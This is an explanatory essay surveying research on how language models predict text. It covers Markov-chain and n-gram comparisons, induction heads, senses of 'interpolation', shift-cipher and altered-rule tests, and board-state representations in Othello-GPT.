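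Zekri and colleagues' smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. Its states are the 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 strings of one to three tokens. From 01 the chain can move only to 010 or 011, and from 010 only to 100 or 101. The probabilities of all such moves fit in a 14 × 14 matrix with at most two nonzero entries in each row. The team trained a small transformer on a string of 40 digits, gave it every possible input and filled in the matrix from its outputs.

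Nobody could do this for a large model. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible moves, while its training text contained 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

So a language model is a Markov chain, but this doesn't explain how the model works, because the proof assumes nothing about how the input text is turned into output probabilities. Any program that turns a limited amount of text into probabilities for the next token qualifies. This includes Block's lookup machine, if it were stored on an impossibly large disk, and a program that writes a couplet by choosing the rhyme first. The name suggests a short memory because Shannon's chains used only the last word or two. But when the states are whole contexts, the state at the end of the couplet's second line still includes "grab it".

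A model that had already selected "rabbit" would still satisfy the Markov property, even though it carries stored activations from one step to the next, because the software can recompute those activations from the earlier tokens.

The equivalence does have mathematical uses. For example, Zekri and colleagues use it to study how a model behaves over very long runs and how temperature affects this. Their toy model took about 300 steps to settle into its long-run distribution at a temperature of 1, and about 30 at 2. But the analysis still takes the model's probabilities as given.

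Shannon's chains and transformers differ most importantly in how they arrive at next-word probabilities. A count table has a separate entry for each context, so the entry for "the dog saw" can't be used to predict what follows "the puppy saw". A transformer computes every probability with the same parameters, so training on one context changes its predictions for others.

Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) test this difference well in *What's in a Tree?* because they hold the context length fixed. Their "tree-grams" are n-gram models in that they use only the previous n − 1 tokens, but they learn their probabilities by gradient descent instead of counting. They represent each token as a vector and combine neighbouring vectors in stages until one vector summarises the context. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, tree-grams did much better than counted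 models and matched large transformers with the same context up to about n = 8. A model given the same seven tokens as a count table can therefore make better predictions. With longer contexts, deep transformers did better than tree-grams.

### How well counts imitate a transformer

A transformer could still behave much like a count table most of the time, even if it is capable of more. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested this most directly by comparing transformers with counts from their training text.

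Nguyen's rules are more flexible than an ordinary n-gram model. Each of the 378 distinct rules uses up to the last seven tokens, and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. Suppose the context is "the tired dog". One rule counts what follows exactly those words in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, so it pools the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". For every token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the two had the same most probable next token.

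On text outside the training set, the model's top prediction matched that of the best rule in 79% of cases for a model with 160 million parameters trained on TinyStories, and in 68% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia. In one story, the model's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play". The best rule, based on counts of what follows a full stop, then any word, then "loved to", gave the same prediction. The next word in the story was "climb".

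Nguyen selected the rule for each token after looking at the transformer's output, so these high numbers don't mean that a table could replace 79% of the transformer. When he fixed one rule in advance, ordinary backoff with up to seven tokens, agreement fell to 56.7% on TinyStories and 43.9% on Wikipedia. A large part of predicting text is knowing which words in the context matter, and the higher figures depend on the transformer for that part. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls his rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations.

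Agreement on the top token is also a fairly loose standard. Nguyen measured the distance between the full sets of probabilities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With the best rule for each token, this distance averaged 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia.

Some of the remaining 21% and 32% of predictions are probably accidents of training. Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders, and his rules fitted worst where the models disagreed. In other cases the rule predicted better than the transformer. Later in Roxy's story, after "She", the transformer's top prediction was "would", while the rule correctly gave "climb", the first part of "climbed". The remainder also includes predictions that depend on text more than seven tokens back. In the "rabbit" couplet, for example, the line break and the six words before the rhyme fill all seven places, so the rules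 cannot take "grab it" into account. Nguyen says that a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics goes well beyond rules like these.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used one weighted sum for all tokens instead of choosing a rule for each. The sum predicted the log-probability that a model gave to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context. Across more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training, it explained up to 98% of the variation between words. That peak came early in training, when the models were mostly reproducing word frequencies, so it is weaker support than it sounds for the view that models do surface statistics. The fit then dropped, though it stayed above 50% even for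 the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters. It dropped furthest in the largest models, at the stage when they began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

Model size has a similar effect in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), where the correlation with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia falls from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Nguyen's agreement figures, however, barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This may be because he could pick a new rule for each token, so a larger model's predictions could shift from matching simple rules to matching complicated ones without reducing agreement.

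All of these models are small by current standards. Repeating Nguyen's test on a leading commercial model would require its training text, which companies usually keep private. Speculative decoding provides some indirect evidence. In this technique, a "draft" model that uses little compute proposes tokens, and a large model accepts or rejects them. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) tried n-gram models as drafts for Qwen and Llama models, and the large models accepted the n-gram proposals less often than those of small neural networks.

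### Transformers as imitators of count tables

Conversely, Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for any n-gram model, there is a transformer that reproduces it exactly. In one version of the proof, the transformer has n − 1 attention heads, and each head picks out a different one of the previous n − 1 tokens. The later parts of the network then have the whole context and can output the right probabilities for it. The proof requires a form of attention that can give most positions a weight of exactly zero, so it doesn't cover ordinary transformers, in which the softmax always gives every position some weight.

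This shows that a transformer could be a count table, but not that training produces one. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does. They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 strings from each and trained transformers on them. They also gave the strings to traditional estimators, which count sequences and then adjust for those that didn't occur. They scored each method by its KL divergence from the true model, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

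In some of the random models, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities. In others, the probabilities came from a shared formula applied to vectors for the symbols, so similar contexts had similar continuations.

| Model that produced the strings | Best counting method | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, n = 6, 16 symbols | 50.35 | 86.38 |
| Shared formula, n = 6, 16 symbols | 3.11 | 3.68 |
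| Shared formula, n = 12, 256 symbols | 89.90 | 33.99 |

Counting won clearly when the probabilities were arbitrary. This is a problem with 16⁵, or about a million, unrelated contexts, and the only thing to do is memorise each one. The transformer won when the contexts were too numerous to count but had a common structure. (A simpler neural network built specifically for n-gram models beat both methods on the shared formulas, with a score of 11.20 on the largest.)

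Svete and colleagues found that small transformers did poorly at learning tables of word sequences from artificial strings, which is evidence against the view that a transformer is essentially a big table of this kind. Transformers do learn some n-gram statistics from real text. Michaelov and colleagues cite studies that found neurons dedicated to particular n-grams and small circuits that predict the next token from the current one alone. These seem to be components of a larger system that relies heavily on similarities between contexts. These findings don't settle whether "interpolation" is a good name for using such similarities.

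### Induction heads

Another limitation of a count table is that its entries don't change in response to a prompt, however much training text it was built from. Suppose a user writes a story about a woman named Zelka Morrow, a name that appears nowhere in the corpus. When "Zelka" appears for the second time, a person would expect "Morrow" to follow, but the table has no entry for "Zelka", so the model backs off to the words that are most common in general.

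Transformers handle this with attention heads called induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in their 2021 study of small transformers. The mechanism needs two layers. If each name is one token, it works like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a head copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Morrow" now records that the previous token was "Zelka".
2. When the text reaches "Zelka" again, the induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Zelka". It therefore attends to "Morrow".
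3. The head copies "Morrow" from that position and raises its score as the next token.

The parameters contain a general procedure for finding the last time the current token appeared and predicting the token that followed it, but nothing about Zelka Morrow. The procedure works for any repeated pair of tokens, including random ones.

One can describe the result of an induction head as a bigram model of the prompt. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) defines such estimators, which apply the counting formula to the prompt instead of a corpus. A conventional program could do the same. Induction heads are therefore evidence against the claim that the model is a fixed table of corpus counts, but not against the broader claim that it works with statistics.

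Researchers have tested whether models depend on induction heads by removing them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial token sequences that models had to learn from the prompt. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way of using the pattern.

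The contribution of induction heads to more complex tasks is less clear. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads appear abruptly early in training and that removing them eliminates most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. But *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt contained a few worked examples, removing induction heads did less damage than removing "function-vector" heads, which carry information about what the task is. It also reports that in ordinary next-token prediction, induction heads became more important further into a text, where there is more earlier text to match.

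Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the point in training at which induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat within a text and how reliably the first token predicts the second. The more a text repeats itself in this way, the more induction heads lower the loss.

An induction head can only copy a token already in the prompt. The first line of the couplet contains "carrot" and "grab it" but not "rabbit", so the model must have found its rhyme another way.

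## What interpolation means and where it fits

People who call language models interpolators often mean roughly that a model handles a new case by drawing on nearby cases from its training. If the temperature was 10 degrees at noon and 14 at two o'clock, 12 is a sensible guess for one o'clock. Similarly, a transformer can use what it learned from "the dog saw" when it reads "the puppy saw".

With text, it is less clear what "nearby" and "between" mean. People use the word "interpolation" in at least four senses, which make different predictions:

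| Sense | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | The model reproduces the right answer for every training example | Training examples that it gets wrong |
| Convex hull | The new cases that the model handles well lie between training cases | Good answers to cases outside the region that the training cases enclose |
| Similarity to stored examples | Accuracy falls as a case gets further from the most similar training examples | Good answers to cases unlike any in training |
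| Recombining familiar text | Nothing definite, until someone says what the pieces are and how the model may combine them | No output at all, for the same reason |

### Fitting every training point

In mathematics, a function interpolates a set of points if it passes through all of them, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i. This says little about what the function does elsewhere. Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The function y = x passes through all three, but so does

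y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

At x = 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 10.

A network with enough parameters can fit its training data exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) cites a substantial body of experiments in which this happened. Classical statistics would predict poor results on new data, because such a network has also fitted the noise in its training data, but the experiments show that exact fit is compatible with good generalisation as well as bad.

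Large language models don't fit their training text exactly. Many documents begin with the same few words and then continue differently. If two documents share an opening, a model does best by giving each continuation a probability of one half, which produces a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on each. A loss of zero would require a probability of 1 for both, which is impossible. Llama 3.1 405B also had about 37 training tokens for every parameter, which limits how much of the remaining text it could memorise. A model can still memorise particular passages, but this sense of interpolation is wrong as a description of the whole system.

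### Inside the convex hull

Another definition concerns where the new cases lie. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them:

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and they all add up to 1.

In one dimension, the hull is everything from the smallest point to the largest. For a model trained on temperatures of 0, 10 and 30 degrees, 20 is inside the hull and 40 is outside. In two dimensions, if the points are pins in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates in this sense when it makes a prediction for a point inside the hull, and extrapolates when the point is outside.

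Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that extrapolation almost always happens with more than about 100 dimensions.

If 100 training points and a new point come from the same source, then in one dimension the new point is equally likely to hold any rank among the 101. It has a 2/101 chance of being the smallest or largest, so it lies inside the hull 98% of the time. In more dimensions, it can lie inside the hull only if it is neither the smallest nor the largest in any of them. If the dimensions are independent, the probability of this is (99/101)^d for d dimensions, which is 82% for 10 dimensions, 14% for 100 and about two in a billion for 1,000.

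Even these figures overstate how often a point is inside the hull, because a point can be within the range of the data on every dimension and still be outside it. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) doesn't contain (0.9, 0.9), although both coordinates are between 0 and 1.

More data helps, but the amount needed grows exponentially. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of training points is above

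2^(d/2) / d,

and almost certainly falls outside if it is below. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 10¹³, which is close to the number of tokens in Llama 3.1 405B's training text. For 200 dimensions, it is about 6 × 10²⁷. The vectors inside large language models have thousands of dimensions.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made a similar argument, based on the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies close to its boundary. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, for example, the outermost 1% of the radius contains all but 0.004% of the volume. New points therefore tend to fall near the edge, with little data beyond them.

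An obvious reply is that real data isn't spread evenly through a ball, and that a trained network may rearrange it so that new cases do fall between old ones. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with an image network that represents each picture as 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
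|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photos (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Larger photos (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 of the 512 dimensions, hardly any photos were still inside the hull. This doesn't show that neural networks cope well with cases very unlike their training data, although the paper's title makes it sound like praise for them. A point just outside the hull counts as extrapolation as much as one far away. Balestriero and colleagues conclude more modestly that we can learn little about how well a model will do from whether a point is inside the hull.

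### A learned space with few dimensions

The best objection to the hull argument is that it uses the wrong space. Suppose a network represents a compass direction by two activations, the cosine and sine of the angle. Training covers only 0 degrees, which becomes (1, 0), and 90 degrees, which becomes (0, 1). A new direction of 45 degrees is halfway between them, but its activations are (0.71, 0.71). The hull of the two training points is the line segment between them, whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). The new direction is therefore inside the hull if we use the angle but outside it if we use the activations.

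Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such hidden quantities in small networks that classify digits and photos. The last layer before the output had 128 neurons. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress their activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct the activations from those numbers. He then ran the classifier on the reconstructed activations. If it classified images as well as before, the few numbers had kept all the information it needed.

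Four to eight numbers were enough, and better classifiers needed fewer. In this small space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

This doesn't contradict the measurements of Balestriero and colleagues, who anticipated the objection. They show that data on a curved line behaves like high-dimensional data if the line winds through many dimensions, because the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data. They also warn that reducing the number of dimensions can make points look as if they lie between others when they don't. For instance, no corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but some do when the cube is projected onto a plane. Bonnasse-Gahot can reply that his reduction preserved the classifier's accuracy. The two papers differ mainly in which coordinates they use, and the definition of a hull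 doesn't determine which are right. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation even in a moderate-sized space of 64 learned features, to an extent that is "significant yet limited".

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that with 16 numbers, when about half of the test images were inside the hull, being inside or outside wasn't a very good predictor of whether the classifier got an image right. The distance to the nearest training image mattered much more. The classifier was usually right about images just outside the hull if they were close to a training example, and it risked misclassifying images inside the hull that were far from any.

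These experiments used small image classifiers. Hulls are harder to define for language models because no text lies halfway between "the rabbit" and "the carrot", so we first have to choose vectors to represent the texts. The hull description almost certainly fails if we use the model's own activations, which have thousands of dimensions. It may succeed with a few hidden quantities, but someone first has to find them and show that the model uses them.

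### Weighting stored examples by similarity

Bonnasse-Gahot's result about distance suggests a different picture, in which a model answers by comparing the new case with examples it has stored. A kernel machine works like this. Its output for a new case x is

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b,

where the kernel K measures how similar x is to each training example and the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on say how much each example counts. The output is a weighted vote of remembered examples.

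Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that one can write any network trained by gradient descent in roughly this form. The proof follows the effect of a single training step. The gradient of the output at x, written ∇f(x), lists how much the output would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training on an example xᵢ moves the parameters along ∇f(xᵢ), by an amount that depends on the loss for that example. This also changes the output for x, in proportion to the dot product

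K_t(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ),

which uses the parameters at time t in training. If the same parameters matter for both cases, the product is large, and learning about xᵢ has a large effect on the answer for x. Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the network before training and L′ᵢ(t) is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the output.

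Domingos concludes that a network's parameters are in effect a superposition of its training examples. He thinks this casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data. He also thinks it helps explain why networks can fail on cases far from their training data. If he is right, a language model interpolates between its training texts in a strong sense.

The formula is correct, but a model it describes may still have learned a rule. For example, the model f(x) = wx has one parameter, w. If w starts at 0 and the model trains on one example, x = 2 with the answer 6, using half the squared error as the loss, training ends at w = 3. The model now multiplies by three, so for x = 1,000 it gives 3,000. The kernel form gives the same result. The gradient of f(x) with respect to w is x, so the similarity between the new case and the training example is 1,000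 × 2 = 2,000. The model's error on the example, added up over training, is 1.5, and 2,000 × 1.5 = 3,000. "It multiplies by three" and "it weights a stored example by similarity" are both accurate descriptions of this model, which gives the right answer arbitrarily far from its data.

The comparison is also less informative because deep networks weight examples differently from ordinary kernel machines. Domingos himself notes that the weights of the examples depend on the new case x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine fixes them in advance. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret and suggest keeping the integral instead. The integral shows that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

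In real networks, as Guo and colleagues point out, the similarity measure too depends on the data and changes during training, whereas in an idealised network of infinite width it stays fixed. The best real networks clearly outperform kernel machines whose similarity measure comes from a random, untrained network. This undermines Domingos's point about representations, because changing which cases the network treats as similar is much of what people mean by learning a representation.

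Domingos assumed that training moves in infinitely small steps, and later work has relaxed that assumption. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version of the theorem for classifiers trained in ordinary steps with the kind of loss that language models use. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to Adam and other common methods that train on random batches of examples, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. These extensions don't make the theorem more useful in the dispute about language models, because the more training methods it covers, the less it can distinguish one trained network from another. For example, a model that selects "rabbit" at the line break and a model that selects it at the last word both have a kernel form.

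The claim that accuracy falls with distance from the training data is different, because it could be false. Courtois and colleagues found that whether it holds depends on the task. Their networks solved simple problems perfectly, and the kernel helped explain how. A network trained on a harder problem, recovering a shape from its boundary, failed on shapes that were too different from those in training.

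To test this claim on a language model, we have to measure distance without looking at the model's answers. Domingos's measure makes this difficult because cases that look far apart can have similar gradients. The peaks of a sine wave, for example, are all close by this measure, however far apart they are along the axis. If we call a case "near" whenever its gradients are similar to those of a training example, we may count every success as interpolation.

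### Recombining familiar text

In everyday arguments about chatbots, "it just interpolates" usually means that the model recombines text it has seen. This is hard to dispute, because a model can only write tokens from its vocabulary, but it is equally true of anyone who writes in English. A proof of a new theorem would also count as recombination, since it would consist of familiar words, symbols and rules of inference.

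Describing a language model as an interpolator is testable if it means that the model depends on familiar text more than the task requires. Such a model should do better on a common task than on a rare one, even if both take the same steps. It should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. If a model carries out a general procedure, neither the task's frequency nor the answer's likelihood should matter much.

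McCoy, who had earlier shown that BERT relies on word overlap, tested these predictions with colleagues on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Shifts of 13, 3 and 1 are much more common on the internet than the others, because 13 is a convention on message boards, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea.

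*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding shift ciphers, using 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. With every other shift, it decoded fewer than 3%. A shift of 2 lies between 1 and 3 and takes no more work than a shift of 3, but GPT-4 decoded only 2% of those sentences. It therefore failed to interpolate between tasks in the everyday sense of the word.

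The likelihood of the answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences and 13% of unlikely ones. Its mistakes often made the text more likely. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, its answers included the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the less a model has learned about how the input determines the answer, the more it relies on which texts are likely in general.

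GPT-4 showed the same difference between common and rare versions of other tasks:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into an invented variant | 13% |

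Sorting numbers provides a useful control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

These results suggest that GPT-4 had no general procedure for shift ciphers, but also that it wasn't simply copying. The encoded sentences were very unlikely to be in its training text, so it must have had some method for the common shifts that worked on new sentences, though the method depended on its having seen that kind of task before.

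The scores have some limits as evidence. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 through its API and noticed that the chat version was much better at reversing lists of words. They also mention that asking a model to write out its steps had greatly improved results on a task similar to the acronym one. They claim only that any errors a model makes will follow this pattern, not that any of the tasks is impossible for a language model.

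### Reasoning models and altered rules

OpenAI's o1 was a good test of that prediction because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of o1 on some of the same tasks. The preview model joined the second letters of words correctly in 99.9% of cases, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Across five pairs of tasks, each with a common and a rare version, it did about equally well on both.

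The difference reappeared on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", so that sorting them required looking at later letters, o1 was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. On the ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

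McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may make likelier mistakes while writing its chain of thought, or it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to a likelier answer. They could see only the length of the chains of thought, so they could not tell which. Either way, the results suggest that a rare task can be harder for a model than a common one, even when the model does it reliably. Similarly, most people can recite the alphabet backwards but take longer than they do forwards.

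Changing the rules of a familiar task is another way to tell a general method from a well-practised one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on them. In one task, the model had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where one carries after 8 instead of 9. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in normal arithmetic but 63 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, or a chess board with the knights and bishops swapped.

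A model might fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added simpler questions to check for this. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some abstract skill but also relied on procedures that only work under the usual rules.

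This conclusion is fair, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed. A person who knows how to add in base 9 will also make more mistakes than in base 10, because habits from base 10 interfere. Above-chance scores are evidence of a transferable method, but lower scores may mean either that the model lacks such a method or that it applies one unreliably.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school maths problems and reported that accuracy fell when the numbers changed. A model that had memorised a published problem should do worse when 12 apples become 17. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so the fall could come from mistakes in calculation.

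These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. o1's scores already show that GPT-4's are a poor guide to the accuracy of later models trained to reason. The pattern that McCoy and colleagues predicted may well last longer than the scores, because it also appeared in o1, although on easy tasks it appeared only in the number of tokens o1 used.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can try to trace a model's answer to particular training documents. OLMoTrace looks for phrases in the training data that match the answer, but a match doesn't show that the document affected the answer. Retraining the model without the document would show whether it did, but doing this for every document would be far too expensive.

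Influence functions use gradients to estimate how the probability of an answer would have changed if a document had counted slightly more or less in training. This is similar to the sum in Domingos's theorem, where each training example contributes separately to the output.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with questions that required reasoning. The factual answers drew on documents that contained the fact, while the reasoning answers drew on documents that showed a procedure for solving that kind of problem. For example, a model needs to have read which city is a country's capital to name it, but pages that solve other equations can help it solve a new one.

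This fits the cipher results well. If a model learns methods from documents that demonstrate them, it should decode new sentences with a common shift and do badly with a shift that few documents demonstrate. This fits less well with the idea that a model answers reasoning questions by finding a similar question and adjusting the stored answer. But a model trained on documents that demonstrate a procedure could learn either the procedure itself or a template that it fills in with new numbers. The influence estimates can't show which it learns, because they connect documents to outputs and leave out the computation in between.

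*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) approaches the question by choosing the training data instead of tracing it afterwards. "Procedural" has a different meaning here and refers to sequences that explicit algorithms generate. Models trained first on certain types of these sequences were later significantly better at particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning. The sequences contain no prose or facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something more abstract that the network learned from their structure, not from recombining familiar sentences.

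The best-supported version of the "interpolation" claim is that language models do better on familiar tasks and likely answers, even when they have a method that works on new cases. This helps us predict when a model will make mistakes, but we can't tell from it what the network computes when it gets the answer right.

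## Internal representations

To rhyme "rabbit" with "grab it", a model needs information about how the words sound, even though it has only processed text. Researchers say that such a model "represents" the sounds, and that models can also represent a position in a board game or the subject of a sentence. If they are right, the network works out something about what the tokens describe before it predicts the next one.

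The word is often used loosely. In his interview with Mounk, David Bau applies "representation" to whatever pattern of activity an input produces in a network. In that sense every network has representations, including one that only counts words. A stricter definition has three conditions. An activation pattern represents something if:

1. it carries information about that thing;
2. the model uses this information to produce its output;
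3. it can be wrong, and its being wrong would explain a mistake in the output.

Tree rings meet only the first condition. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses them as an example of information without representation, because they carry information about the tree's age but the tree doesn't use them to track it. A car's fuel gauge meets all three conditions for the driver. If the needle sticks at half full, the driver passes the last petrol station and runs out of fuel.

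Harding proposed similar conditions for language research in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with most of her account but rejects the third condition, because calling something a representation or a misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain a success or a failure. The condition is still useful as a test. If an activation misrepresents something, the model should give the wrong answer that would have been right if the representation had been accurate.

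Whether an activation is wrong depends on what it is supposed to represent. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates this with a brain response to objects that look like faces. The response is a mistake if it is supposed to detect faces, but correct if it is supposed to detect face-like shapes. We therefore need an assumption about the task, which is easier to justify for a board game than for ordinary text.

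A probe can establish only the first condition, as with "rabbit" at the line break. If an activation stored only the list of moves in a game, a powerful enough probe could compute the board position from it, even if the model never did.

Representations that meet all three conditions can still differ in how orderly they are. An exact representation would be right in every case. An approximate one follows the same scheme throughout with small errors, and a patchy one works in some cases and fails in others.

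### A model trained on lists of Othello moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-studied example, Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if D4 is black, E4 is white and F4 is empty, Black can play F4, which turns the disc on E4 black. If E4 were already black, this row would not make F4 a legal move. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times since the players placed them.

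The model's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its training data listed moves but did not include the board, the disc colours, the rules or which squares are adjacent. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. In new games, the move rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

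"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2022) tests whether a model trained on Othello games had memorised them. Every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, was removed from the training data. The model's predicted moves were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, even though that network's activations also contained traces of the moves. Training therefore probably produced the board information, but these results don't show whether the model uses it.

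To find out, Li and colleagues stopped the model partway through a run, changed the activations at the last move until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, and let the run continue. They repeated the edit at each later layer because the model otherwise tended to restore the original colour from activations they had not changed.

For each edited board with N legal moves, the researchers compared those moves with the model's N most probable moves, counting as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position when they edited its activations, compared with 2.68 when they did not. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is particularly strong evidence against memorisation, because no training game could have contained those boards.

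The edits also provide evidence for the third condition. After an edit, the activations misrepresented the real game, and the model favoured moves that would have been legal on the false board. However, the experimenters caused these errors. It would take a further study to show that a wrong board also explains the model's own rare mistakes.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded from the failure of their linear probes that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had failed because they were trained to detect each disc's colour. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so a disc that keeps its colour changes category after each move.

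In Othello, a disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. No weighted sum of these two facts, whose disc it is and which colour the player to move has, gives the disc's colour in all four cases. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even when both facts are easy to read. Linear probes for colour were right about 75% of the time, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the perspective of the player to move, reached 99.6%.

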